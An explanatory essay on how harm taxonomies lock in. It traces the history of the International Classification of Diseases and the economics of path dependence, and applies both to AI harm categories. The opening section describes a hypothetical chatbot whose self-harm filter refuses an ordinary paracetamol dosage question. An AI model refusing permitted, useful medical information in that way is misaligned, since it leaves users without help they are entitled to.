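# Why Harm Taxonomies Lock In: The International Classification of Diseases and AI Policy

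## What is a harm taxonomy, and what does it mean for one to lock in?

A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of categories that people use to label harms, count them and decide what to do about them. The best-known example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments have negotiated and revised since the nineteenth century and the World Health Organization (WHO) has maintained since 1948. AI laboratories, benchmark makers and governments now write much newer lists of harmful content for chatbots and other AI systems. People build statistics, software, contracts and laws on these lists. The more they build, the harder it becomes to change a category, and they may eventually keep using a list that most of them would not choose again, which social scientists call lock-in.

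A user with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the chatbot gives the usual daily maximum with a warning about liver damage. If the company's self-harm category includes any information about the size of an overdose, its filter blocks the answer and the user gets a refusal. Another company might classify the same answer as medical advice, which it permits but monitors, so the user gets the answer and the company adds one to a total in its next report. A company with neither category would let the answer through and count nothing. If chatbot advice then began to poison people, that company's own figures would show no sign of it.

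### What a classification consists of

A nomenclature is a list of approved names for things. It would settle, for instance, whether records should read "paracetamol" or "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug. A classification groups things for counting, so it settles whether the toothache question belongs with medical advice or with self-harm. A rubric is a category in a classification, with its code and the terms that belong under it. The axis is the principle behind the grouping. One could sort chatbot exchanges by subject, by what the user seems to intend or by how bad the outcome could be, and each axis would group the toothache question with different exchanges. A residual category, usually given a label such as "other" or "unspecified", holds whatever fits nowhere else.

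An ideal classification sorts everything by a single principle, and each item fits exactly one category. In *How things (actor-net)work*, Bowker and Star (1996) report that no working system they had examined met these requirements, and they doubt that any could. Both were information systems scholars at the University of Illinois, and the ICD was one of their main cases.

The ICD assigns each disease or injury to a code so that clerks in different countries can count the same kind of death in the same category. Governments use it to compile mortality statistics, and hospitals in some countries bill by national versions of it. The full title of the tenth revision, ICD-10, begins "International Statistical Classification", and Bowker and Star point out that "Statistical" means the list includes only diseases that matter statistically. By their count, it classifies diseases along at least four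 overlapping axes. It classifies tuberculosis of the lungs by cause, under infections, but pneumonia, which is usually also an infection, by part of the body, under diseases of the respiratory system. Some categories are compromises between rival schools. For non-Hodgkin's lymphomas, a group of cancers of the lymphatic system, ICD-10 uses the terms of a scheme that sought common ground among several others. The competing terms appear only in the alphabetical index, with a warning that exact equivalents do not always exist. Many people have said that such an inconsistent list is really a nomenclature. Bowker and Star prefer to count anything that people consistently call a classification as one, and the WHO has worked since 1970 on a separate nomenclature of diseases.

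An AI harm taxonomy is a list of categories of harmful content or behaviour used to label, test or block what an AI system takes in or produces. One list can have several uses. Annotators follow its definitions to label example prompts by hand, and engineers use those labels to train a guard model, a classifier that marks prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Testers write questions for each category and publish a score for each, and a regulator may copy the categories into a rule. So if an annotator labels the toothache question as self-harm, that judgement can carry through to the guard model, the test score and the company's report. The WHO maintains the ICD and decides on changes to it, but no single organisation does this for AI harm taxonomies, which differ from one laboratory to the next.

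### How an early choice comes to hold

An arrangement is path dependent when it depends on the order of past choices and not only on its present merits. The standard example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early machine to stop its typebars from clashing, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington nearly finished the layout in 1873. QWERTY still had only a small lead at the start of the 1880s. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines then, and engineers were already designing typewriters that had no typebars to clash.

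Then came touch typing, late in that decade, which its pioneers fitted to the Remington keyboard from the start. David names three conditions that did the rest:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typist's memory of the keys and the machine on the desk had to match.
- **Economies of scale across the system.** Every QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more worth having, and every trained typist made the machines more worth buying.
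- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not cheaply unlearn one.

Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option. In an AI laboratory, the closest equivalent to typists' memory of the keyboard is probably the stock of labelled examples. Engineers can rename a category in the software in an afternoon, but the examples people have already labelled still follow the old definition.

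The term "path dependence" has become looser as it has spread. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found that some writers used it for any sequence in which earlier events affect later ones, which means little more than that history matters. He reserves it for processes in which each step along a path makes another step along it more likely, because leaving the path gets harder. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls settles at a stable figure, but nobody can predict it beforehand, and the first few draws influence it most.

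The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied the same idea to the choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He showed that chance events can commit an economy to a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change.

Suppose there are two harm taxonomies, A and B. A gives each user a benefit of 10, plus 1 for every other user of A, because laboratories that share categories can compare results and exchange data. B is better drawn and gives each user 14, plus 1 for every other user of B. Six laboratories adopted A before anyone had written B, and a seventh now has to choose between them.

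| Laboratories already on A (none on B) | Newcomer's benefit from A | Newcomer's benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | 14 |
| 59 | 69 | 14 |

With six laboratories already using A, the newcomer also chooses A, because it would get 16 from A and only 14 from B. All seven now get 16 each, though they would get 20 each if they all used B. No laboratory has made a mistake, but none can do better by switching to B alone, because it would then get only 14.

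The threshold is a lead of four users. In general, a user who prefers B will still choose A once A's lead exceeds B's extra merit divided by the value of one more fellow user, which here is 4 ÷ 1. A does not need to have come first. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the payoffs in Arthur's own model, where two types of agent with opposite tastes arrive in random order, each type equally likely. Agents follow their own tastes while the two technologies stay close. A chance run of agents who prefer A can push its lead past the threshold, and from then on even agents who prefer B choose A, so the lead only grows.

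The "plus 1" stands for what Pierson, following Arthur, calls a coordination effect. He lists three other reasons people settle on one option: high set-up costs favor sticking with it, skill grows with use, and people want to back the option they expect everybody else to back. The last could give a laboratory reason to adopt the list before any other laboratory had, if it expected regulators to settle on it.

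### Merit, switching costs and the QWERTY dispute

David concluded that competition had driven the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak had helped to patent in 1932. According to those experiments, typists who switched became efficient enough to cover the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

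Later work has cast doubt on that evidence. In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and early contests between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a popular account, describes a 1956 test by the US General Services Administration that failed to confirm the Navy's result, and later research that found little or no advantage for Dvorak. The dispute continues in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, where Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that David's article fixed two misconceptions in many readers' minds. The critics seem to have the better case on the keyboard's merits. If they are right, QWERTY's survival needs no special explanation, and a harm taxonomy that has lasted for decades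 may likewise have lasted because it is about as good as the available alternatives.

Liebowitz and Margolis also make a wider objection that applies beyond keyboards. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues that writers on path dependence conflate three situations. In the first, a path is costly to leave but may be as good as any other. In the second, a choice looks bad in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, which they call third-degree path dependence, people take or keep a worse path even though a feasible better one is known. They argue that only the third is a market failure. They also count switching costs as real costs, so a firm that keeps its old machinery because new machinery would cost more in total is behaving sensibly.

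They also expect third-degree cases to be rare, because anyone who knows of a better path can make money by leading others onto it. The owner of a technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. Their example is video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours against Betamax's two. Buyers could see the advantage, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax despite Sony's early lead.

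This remedy can work well for the seven laboratories on list A. If someone owned list B, the owner could cover the first mover's drop from 16 to 14 by paying it slightly more than 2. The second laboratory would lose nothing by following, the third would gain, and the rest would follow without payment. With sixty laboratories on A, the first mover would fall from 69 to 14. An owner who covered each mover's immediate loss would pay 784 in total before the remaining laboratories followed without payment, and the move would be worth 240 to all sixty together. Laboratories that trusted the others to follow would ask for less. A joint promise to move on the same day would need no subsidy, but somebody would have to organise it.

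David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that his critics count a case as lock-in only if everyone would be better off leaving it, even after the full cost of negotiating and making the move. Rational people would already have left such a situation, so the definition guarantees that examples will be scarce. He and Arthur use the word for any stable arrangement, good or bad, that people do not leave without some push from outside. People stay in a bad one mostly because of the cost of coordination. David adds that they might have avoided part of that cost by choosing differently at the start, so his point is relevant to anyone still near the start.

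In an earlier paper, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David called some of the critics' reasoning circular because it takes the absence of a correction by the market as proof that nothing needed correcting. He also asked why only one side should carry the burden of proof. That is a fair question about markets in general, but anyone who says that a particular list is inferior still has to show it.

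Pierson gives the stronger reply for public classifications. He argues that political institutions have far weaker means than markets of correcting a bad standard. Nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital against the benefits of improving it. Politics has no measure of performance as clear as a price, politicians look only a short way ahead, and the rules of most political bodies favour the status quo. People who dislike the arrangement often cannot leave it. A government's list of causes of death fits this description well. An AI laboratory's list of harms fits it only in part, because the laboratory can rewrite the list at will. But no laboratory alone controls the comparability between its list and everyone else's, and the whole "plus 1" in the example comes from that comparability.

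### Classifications as infrastructure

Most people never choose the classifications they use, whereas the economists' models assume that people knowingly choose a standard. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe categories as ordinarily invisible, built into forms, permits and software, and noticed mainly when they break down or someone disputes them. The book treats classifications as infrastructure, a concept Star had developed earlier with Karen Ruhleder. Infrastructure in this sense always grows on an installed base, meaning the records, software, training, contracts and laws already in place, and it inherits that base's strengths and limitations. A committee that revises a rubric therefore has to deal with the database fields and habits that people formed around the old one.

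Bowker and Star give an example from American government. In October 1997, the Office of Management and Budget issued a directive that let people choose more than one race in the government's routine data collection, including the census. Bowker and Star conservatively put the cost of carrying it out at several million dollars. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the category, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared losing distinctions that policy relied on. The change still went through, which shows that an installed base makes revision expensive and contentious but not impossible.

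People who adopt a rule can also adopt a classification they never examined. In their 1996 paper, Bowker and Star distinguish a classification, which contains descriptions of things, from a standard, which is a set of agreed rules for making things. They add that "every successful standard imposes a classification system". An instruction to refuse anything in the self-harm rubric is a standard, and a company that adopts it also adopts the rubric, including how the rubric handles toothache. Bowker and Star also observe that legal bodies often enforce standards and that no natural law makes the best standard win. Their examples for the second point, which include QWERTY and VHS, look weak after the work of Liebowitz and Margolis. The point about enforcement doesn't depend on these examples, because a legal duty to use a list removes the choice that the critics' market remedy relies on.

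This sort of inertia usually involves a lot of activity. David remarks that people put a great deal of ingenuity into patches that keep a past mistake from becoming serious, and that the existing arrangement limits which patches they can choose. In a classification, the easiest patch is the residual category. Coders can put awkward cases under "other" without changing any rubric, so complaints die down and the list stays the same. A residual category that keeps growing is therefore a reason to look more closely at the classification.

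Unlike a typist, who chose which keyboard layout to learn, the man with toothache had no part in choosing the rubric that turned his question into a self-harm case. The laboratory may not consider him when it weighs whether to change the rubric.

### A test for lock-in

A taxonomy's age does not show that it has locked in, and neither do complaints about it. A claim of lock-in needs evidence of three things at once:

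1. **A known defect.** People who use or maintain the list can say what it gets wrong, and they knew this while they went on using it.
2. **An available alternative.** Someone has written a better category or a better list, and the users could adopt it. A perfect list that nobody has drawn up does not count.
3. **A cost of switching that explains why the defect stays.** The cost has to be specific, such as relabelling data, breaking a statistical series or losing comparability with others, and it has to account for the delay better than satisfaction with the list does.

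QWERTY probably fails on the first point, because there is little evidence that it is defective. In 1977 Betamax had a known drawback that a rival lacked, and buyers switched to the rival.

Switching costs will usually be the hardest of the three to establish, because people who keep using a list can always say that they like it. Newcomers' behaviour gives some evidence. If current users stay because of their old records, a newcomer without any records should choose the better list. If they stay because sharing a list is valuable, newcomers will join the worse one too, and may well say that they would rather not. It is also evidence of switching costs if users change lists soon after those costs fall.

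Suppose a laboratory knows that its self-harm rubric flags ordinary questions about doses, and it has drafted a new rubric that classifies them as medical advice. The old rubric is locked in if the laboratory keeps it because switching would make this year's counts incomparable with last year's, but not if the laboratory keeps it because its annotators applied the draft less reliably, since in that case the old rubric worked better.

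Passing the test does not mean that users should switch. The seven laboratories on list A would each gain 4 if they all switched to B. If the switching cost were 3 each, they would be better off switching together. If it were 5, they would be better off staying with A, even though they would keep its defect.

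## How did countries agree on one list of causes of death?

In September 1853, the first International Statistical Congress met in Brussels and resolved that all countries should use one list of causes of death. Governments took until 1948 to adopt rules that bound every WHO member to one list unless it opted out. They reached agreement through a series of bargains, in most of which each country gave up as little of its own list as it could.

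*History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011) traces the idea of a shared list to the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, where the display of each nation's industrial goods led visiting statisticians to consider what else they could compare. All three writers had worked on the ICD.

### Two doctors, two axes

The Congress asked William Farr and Marc d'Espine to draft the list. Farr compiled the death statistics of England and Wales, and d'Espine did the same for the canton of Geneva. According to *Dr Marc d'Espine's Statistical Nosology* (Lewes, 1988), nobody else in Europe was doing such work when they began in the late 1830s. They had been politely commenting on each other's systems in print since 1840, and they disagreed about which characteristic to group causes of death by.

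Farr first asked whether a disease spread through a population. He put epidemic diseases in their own class because he thought they indicated how healthy a place was and that sanitary measures could stop them. He grouped most other diseases by the part of the body they affected. D'Espine, who had trained in pathological anatomy in Paris, sorted diseases first by how long they lasted. He objected that a disease might be epidemic in one country and sporadic in another, so no one should permanently label it as either. Farr's plan grouped bronchitis deaths with those from other respiratory diseases, however long the patient had been ill. D'Espine's table for 1854–55 lists acute bronchitis among 55 acute diseases and chronic bronchitis among 68 chronic ones.

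Both schemes separated conditions that a doctor might want to group together. D'Espine wanted tuberculosis in a single group regardless of the part of the body affected, and Farr seems to have taken the suggestion when he revised his list in 1842. But d'Espine's own table separates tuberculous meningitis, which he counted as acute, from tuberculosis of the lungs, which he counted as chronic.

The two men also worked on different scales. Geneva had about 1,500 deaths a year, and d'Espine collected two doctors' reports on each and could discuss individual cases with colleagues. Farr's office received about 150,000 certificates in its first six months. Training and supervising the clerks took so much work that the office seldom made major changes to a list once it was in use. By 1853 each man had about fifteen years of figures classified under his own scheme.

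They submitted rival lists to the Paris session of 1855. The organisers remarked that, after an exchange of letters, the two "had to renounce any hope of agreement". The Congress then adopted a compromise list of 139 disease names in seven languages, sorted roughly into well-defined and ill-defined conditions. Delegates had agreed on names for the diseases without choosing an axis for classifying them.

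Few countries used the list. At the sessions in Paris and in Vienna in 1857, some doctors argued that statisticians had no right to dictate to them, and that a standard list would obstruct progress and limit their freedom to name diseases. D'Espine published a book defending his system in 1858, but he died in March 1860, four months before the Congress met in London. Farr organised the agenda there and left causes of death off it, saying that the Congress had discussed them enough.

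Accounts of the next thirty years differ. According to Moriyama and colleagues and WHO's *ICD-10* (2004), the instruction manual for the tenth revision, statisticians revised the 1855 list in 1864, following Farr's model, and three more times by 1886. Lewes writes that the Congress never again took up a standard list before it collapsed in 1878. Either way, at the end of the 1880s most countries that published cause-of-death statistics still used their own lists. But the most important of those lists grouped diseases by body site, as Farr's did, and many English-speaking countries, including British colonies, had copied London's list.

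### Why Bertillon's list spread

The International Statistical Institute (ISI) replaced the Congress in 1885. The ISI asked Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for the City of Paris, to prepare a new list at its Vienna meeting in 1891, and adopted his proposal in Chicago in 1893. It counts his list as the first of its international classifications. Bertillon's grandfather, Achille Guillard, had proposed the 1853 resolution.

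Bertillon made the list easy for countries to adopt by offering three versions, with 44, 99 and 161 conditions. Each shorter list summarised the longer ones, so a small office could publish 44 totals and a large one 161, and a reader could still compare them by combining the larger office's totals into the 44 categories. L. Guillaume, the director of the Swiss statistical bureau, had suggested the three versions.

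Bertillon based his main headings on body site, as all the main lists already did. He argued that groupings based on the nature of diseases lost their meaning over time, while people could still recognise the individual diseases. He also treated the headings as a convenience. When delegates complained about them in 1900, he replied that the shortest list had no headings. He had made the choice of grouping matter less than it did in 1855, when an argument over it caused the project to fail.

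The list also came with instructions. Bertillon had taken disease names from commonly used dictionaries and assigned each to a category, which gave clerks in French towns what he called "a sort of medical dictionary". He added rules for difficult certificates, including one that clerks should code what the doctor wrote and not guess what he meant. Paris had been trying out the classification since 1885, and other French towns had used it too, so foreign offices were considering a system already in use.

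Nobody can say how much each of these features contributed, but the pattern of adoption suggests that the difficulty of changing lists mattered. By 1899 the United States, Canada and Mexico had adopted the list, along with parts of South America and some European cities. Most European countries were interested but did not want to change their existing lists. The United States had no existing series of national figures to disrupt, because it began compiling annual mortality statistics only in 1900, with ten states and the District of Columbia. In Britain, local sanitary authorities adopted Bertillon's list, while the Registrars-General, who had decades of figures, kept their own version of Farr's until 1911.

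### A promise to revise every ten years

In 1898, the American Public Health Association proposed that countries revise the list every ten years to keep up with medicine, but make only the minimum necessary changes, for continuity. The ISI approved the plan in outline in 1899, and in the same resolution pressed the statistical offices of Europe to adopt the existing list "in principle and without revision". An office that disliked a category could therefore adopt the list immediately and argue about the category at the next conference.

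The Association also proposed a voting system that gave one vote for every 1,000 registered deaths and required a two-thirds majority for any change. England and Wales, with more than 300,000 deaths a year in Farr's time, would have had over 300 votes, while Geneva would have had one. Countries that did not register deaths would have had no votes.

The conferences seem never to have needed the scheme. Delegates from 26 countries attended the first one in Paris in August 1900 and agreed on a detailed list of 179 groups and a short list of 35. Bertillon had collected comments beforehand and brought a revised draft, and he prepared for the next two conferences the same way. For the 1920 revision, he sent proposals to more than 500 people. Delegates received texts that already reflected a consensus, so they could finish within days and rarely had to vote.

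So much of the work depended on Bertillon that his illness after the 1920 conference delayed it. He had not yet prepared the final text showing which terms belonged in which rubric, so countries had to draw up their 1921 lists with only partial knowledge of it. The complete French version came out in 1923, a year after his death.

The timing of the revisions depended on the census as well as on medicine. A death rate is the number of deaths in a category divided by the population, and most countries count their population every ten years. The second conference was due in 1910 but met in July 1909, because the US Census Office needed the new categories for death rates based on its 1910 count. In the 1950s a WHO expert committee recommended holding conferences in years ending in 5. Countries could then start using the new categories in years ending in 8 and gain some experience with them before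 the next census.

WHO eventually found ten years between revisions too short. It had to consult so many countries and organisations that work on each revision began before anyone had properly evaluated the last. With its members' agreement, it moved the conference for the tenth revision from 1985 to 1989.

### Why some countries stayed out

Regular revision kept the list up to date but damaged the statistics compiled with it. CDC's *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)* notes that new revisions usually cause major disruptions in mortality time series. Bertillon had already met this worry in 1909, when he told ISI that Europe was proving more resistant than other regions because countries wished to be "comparable with each other but above all comparable with themselves".

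Twenty years later, Wyler (1929) explained in *Nomenclatures suisse et internationale des causes de décès* why his employer, the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, would not adopt the international list. Adopting it would make comparison with earlier Swiss figures very difficult. It would also subject Swiss statistics to a revision every ten years, and he noted that the latest draft contained changes of some importance.

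Wyler also thought the Swiss list was better for Swiss purposes. It had 124 subdivisions for accidents where the international draft had 19, and 49 for malignant tumours where the draft had 9. The international list also had categories for beriberi and pellagra, diseases unknown in Switzerland. The Swiss were willing to change their list. They had replaced it in 1901 and again in 1921, and Wyler reported that the three versions remained comparable apart from minor exceptions. Their main objection seems to have been that other people would decide what to change and when.

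According to Wyler, the Scandinavian states, Italy, Germany and Switzerland were the only important countries still outside the system in 1929. France, which hosted every conference, and Belgium were in the system but applied only the abridged list. The Swiss scheme already fitted that list in outline, so Wyler argued that Switzerland had in practice joined too. He could match 40 per cent of the international draft's 257 subdivisions directly with Swiss ones, and 71 per cent if he merged categories.

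The Swiss still came to the 1929 conference and bargained. They asked for carcinoma to be listed separately from other malignant tumours. The conference refused after a long discussion, mainly because English-speaking countries used "cancer" for all malignant tumours. It did agree to make it compulsory to record work and traffic accidents. The Swiss delegates signed a convention that committed them only to making a recommendation to their government. They refused to sign a second document, proposed by Italy, that was meant to lead to a treaty between governments.

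### Two organisations and one list

After Bertillon's death, two organisations prepared to revise the list. ISI regarded the list as its own and revived the committee it had first set up in 1893. The Health Organisation of the new League of Nations appointed its own statistical experts, took a more medical view, and wrote to governments about the revision. Moriyama and colleagues suspect "a certain tension" between the two organisations.

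The French Foreign Ministry and the League's Secretary-General exchanged letters and agreed that ISI and the League would share the work. A Mixed Commission, with four members from each, drafted the 1929 and 1938 revisions. ISI kept influence over its list, the League gained some, and governments received a single set of proposals.

By 1938, people had built so much on the list that delegates to that year's conference changed as little as they could, even in the numbering, though they accepted some changes for scientific reasons. They rearranged the section on pregnancy and childbirth within its existing range of code numbers. They shortened the part on suicide to make room for new categories for transport, machine and mining accidents.

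### One list for the sick and the dead

Until the 1940s the international list mainly covered causes of death. The early conferences had adopted parallel lists for sickness, made by splitting some of the categories for deaths, but these had too little detail and were never widely accepted. Several countries wrote their own. Canada published a code with about 380 disease categories in 1936, and Britain and the United States published longer ones in 1944. All three followed the general order of the list for deaths.

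In 1945 the US government set up a committee, with Canadian members and British advisers, to decide which cause to count when a death certificate listed several. The committee concluded that it should first settle the classification, and that one list should serve for both illness and death, because even an office that compiled only sickness statistics had to code patients who died. A subcommittee from England, Canada and the United States wrote a draft in Washington in the spring of 1946, and agencies in the three countries tested it on their own records.

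The war had ended the League of Nations, and WHO's Interim Commission had inherited its part in the revision. The Commission's experts sent the North American committee's draft to governments for comment and amended it. A conference in Paris adopted the result in April 1948 as the sixth revision, ICD-6. It had about 800 categories for diseases and injuries, up from 200 in 1938, and a new section for mental disorders. Its numbering left room for later additions. The three countries that wrote and tested the draft probably had more influence over it than any voting scheme would have given them. Hospitals soon found the longer list useful for indexing their records.

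The legal basis changed in the same year. Delegates to the earlier conferences had promised only to recommend the list to their governments. A 1934 international agreement on cause-of-death statistics had also adopted the lists, but it bound only the governments that joined it. In its constitution, WHO (1946) took on the task of establishing and revising "international nomenclatures of diseases, of causes of death". On 24 July 1948 the first World Health Assembly adopted Regulations No. 1, which obliged members to code deaths by the new classification and publish the figures every year. The regulations applied in full to each member unless its government told WHO within twelve months that it was staying out or exempting itself from particular articles.

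*World Health Organization Regulations No. 1 regarding Nomenclature* (1955), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, names 52 states for which the regulations took effect on 1 January 1950, 11 of them with reservations. Italy, Denmark and Norway, which had not joined in 1929, joined without reservations, and West Germany followed in 1952. Sweden and Switzerland also joined, but with reservations on the articles that required them to code and publish by the international list. The regulations had not come into force for three members, China, Pakistan and Laos.

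The regulations still gave governments some choice in how much detail to publish. A country that could not publish national figures by the detailed list could use an intermediate list of 150 causes, and a list of only 50 for towns and rural areas. Bertillon had won over reluctant offices the same way, by offering shorter lists.

### What survived, and why

In 1855 Farr had proposed five groups: epidemic diseases, constitutional or general diseases, local diseases arranged by site, developmental diseases, and injuries. WHO says this pattern is still recognisable in the chapters of ICD-10 and has "stood the test of time", though it is "in some ways arbitrary".

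In April 1927 ISI's committee considered a proposal to replace the list with a classification that gave more weight to the causes of disease, but judged it premature. The members chose to reclassify diseases by cause one at a time, as knowledge of those causes grew. They also favoured a rule that when a disease's name consists of a noun and an adjective, the adjective should usually determine its category. Tuberculous meningitis, for instance, would go under tuberculosis rather than diseases of the nervous system.

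Later conferences moved many diseases in this way. In 1938 delegates moved two late forms of syphilis, tabes dorsalis and general paralysis, from diseases of the nervous system to infectious diseases. In 1965 delegates moved diarrhoeal diseases there too, but rejected a similar proposal for influenza and pneumonia, which is why pneumonia is classed as a respiratory disease while tuberculosis of the lungs is classed as an infectious one.

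The most direct test came before ICD-10, when WHO asked its collaborating centres, the national offices that help maintain the ICD, to experiment with other structures. Moriyama and colleagues report that trials of various two-axis designs "demonstrated that the traditional organization of ICD could not be improved". That conclusion is probably too strong, because the centres had spent years working with the old structure and its users had built their data systems around it. The cost of adapting such systems was the main reason WHO had originally planned few changes for ICD-9. These conditions favoured the old structure, but WHO did look for a better one and did not find it.

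A claim of lock-in requires a known defect, an available alternative and an obstacle to switching that explains why the defect stays. Farr's arrangement has had known defects since d'Espine first criticised it in 1840, but the evidence for a better alternative is weak at every stage. D'Espine's list was a serious rival in 1855, yet Lewes wonders whether it would have survived later changes in medical knowledge. In 1927 nobody knew enough about the causes of many diseases to base a whole list on them. The designs that WHO tried before ICD-10 did no better. The evidence therefore suggests that Farr's arrangement lasted more because of its modest merits than because of inertia. It works well enough, and conferences could correct it one disease at a time.

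Headings by body site gained their early lead partly by luck. Bertillon chose them because the main statistical offices already used them. The offices did so partly because Britain, unlike Geneva, had colonies, and partly because d'Espine died before the question was settled.

Inertia explains more about the national lists. Switzerland comes closest to passing the test. Its statisticians knew that their figures did not match other countries', they had a published alternative, and Wyler named the drawbacks that kept them from adopting it. But he also believed that the Swiss list was better, and for Swiss purposes he may have been right.

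## How do statisticians keep a record comparable when the categories change?

Statisticians keep figures comparable across a revision by coding the same records under both the old and new categories, then using the difference to adjust the older figures. This works well for national totals but less well for small groups of people. It does not make different countries code records the same way, and they have often coded them differently.

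William King was chief statistician for vital statistics at the US Census Office when it adopted the first international list. In the preface to the American edition, *Manual of international classification of causes of death* (1902), he ranked consistency above accuracy. Moriyama and colleagues quote him as saying it was "much more important" that offices everywhere put deaths reported in the same terms under the same titles than that "the assignment be absolutely correct".

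Anyone studying trends in medical figures can tolerate an error that stays the same from year to year. Suppose clerks always put one pneumonia death in ten under some other heading. If pneumonia deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,200, the published figures rise from 900 to 1,080, and both show an increase of 20 per cent. If the clerks correct their mistake between the two years, the published figures rise from 900 to 1,200, which overstates the increase as a third even though the second year's count is now right. A revision of the ICD can distort the trends in many categories at once, which is partly why the Swiss office did not want other people's revisions every ten years.

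### Coding the same deaths twice

Bridge coding means coding the same records under the old and the new classification to measure what the change alone does to the counts. The commission that drafted the 1929 revision recommended it, and the 1938 conference asked countries to do it with deaths from 1940. The result for each category is its comparability ratio:

*comparability ratio = deaths in the category under the new revision ÷ deaths in the category under the old revision*

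The ratio is above 1 if the new revision puts more deaths in the category than the old one did, and below 1 if it puts fewer. Statisticians multiply an old count by the ratio to make it comparable with new ones.

The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths from 1999 onward. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues used ICD-10 to recode deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes (*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, 2001). Their sample covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. Most of the remaining deaths had certificates that the coding software had rejected and that staff had not yet coded by hand. Statistics Canada did a similar exercise with Canadian deaths from 1999 (*Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada*). It was the agency's first such exercise for a new revision.

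In the American study, influenza and pneumonia had a ratio of 0.6982, meaning about 698 deaths were assigned to them under ICD-10 for every 1,000 under ICD-9. The drop came from a coding rule. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Both revisions had a rule for cases where the condition coders had selected was obviously a consequence of another one on the certificate, but the rule applied to pneumonia far more widely in ICD-10. If a doctor listed a stroke followed by pneumonia, coders could count the death as pneumonia under ICD-9 but would count it as a stroke under ICD-10.

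| Influenza and pneumonia, United States | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1998, as coded under ICD-9 | 91,871 |
| 1998, multiplied by 0.6982 | 64,144 |
| 1999, preliminary count under ICD-10 | 63,686 |

Deaths from influenza and pneumonia seem to fall by 30.7 per cent in a year without the adjustment, but by only 0.7 per cent with it. Someone who compared the raw totals might credit a vaccine with saving 28,000 lives, when nearly all of the difference came from counting such deaths under heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes. CDC's *Comparability Ratio* gives a ratio of 0.6974, which would make the adjusted fall 0.6 per cent, so the exact ratio hardly matters here.

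Deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease instead rose under ICD-10, with a ratio of 1.5536. Under ICD-9, if a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's dementia" and not "Alzheimer's disease", the death counted as presenile dementia. ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's. This change and the pneumonia rule changed the list of leading causes of death. When Anderson and colleagues ranked the 1996 deaths under each revision, Alzheimer's disease was outside the top ten under ICD-9 and eighth under ICD-10, while chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

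The Alzheimer's ratio also went out of date quickly. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-9 rose only from 21,397 to 22,725, but those coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Anderson and colleagues therefore estimate that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69. Even if the true number of these deaths had not changed between 1998 and 1999, the official count would have jumped from 22,725 to about 38,400. An analyst who used the 1996 ratio would have expected about 35,300 and reported the other 3,100 as a real increase.

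### What a ratio leaves out

A comparability ratio gives only the net change. If a category loses 200 deaths and gains 200 different ones, its ratio is 1.00. This does not affect a national total, but it can distort the results of a study that follows individual people. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used 2,296,922 American deaths coded under both revisions to check how often each death fell in the same category under both. In the category with the least agreement, only 26 per cent of the deaths assigned to it under one revision were also assigned to it under the other. If most of the workers exposed to some dust died before 1999 and most of the unexposed ones died later, the change of revision could create or hide a difference in risk between the two groups.

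National ratios may not suit smaller groups either. CDC warns against applying them to particular ages, races or sexes, because these groups die of different mixtures of causes. An old person who dies with pneumonia is more likely than a young one to have another disease on the death certificate, so the pneumonia ratio is presumably lower for the old.

Bridge coding also starts from what the doctor wrote, so coding old certificates twice can't reveal a change in how doctors fill them out. In 1989 the United States added a fourth line to the part of the death certificate where doctors list the chain of causes, and recorded deaths from diabetes rose abruptly. In the late 1960s doctors took up a new, vaguer term for chronic lung disease, and recorded deaths from asthma, bronchitis and emphysema fell.

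Even so, bridge coding removes some of the reason for keeping a bad category. An office that knows how far a revision has shifted its figures can correct them, and an AI laboratory could do the same by labelling one set of test prompts under both the old and new categories. Breaking the series is then a reason against revision only to the extent that a bridge-coding study is expensive or its corrections are unreliable for some categories.

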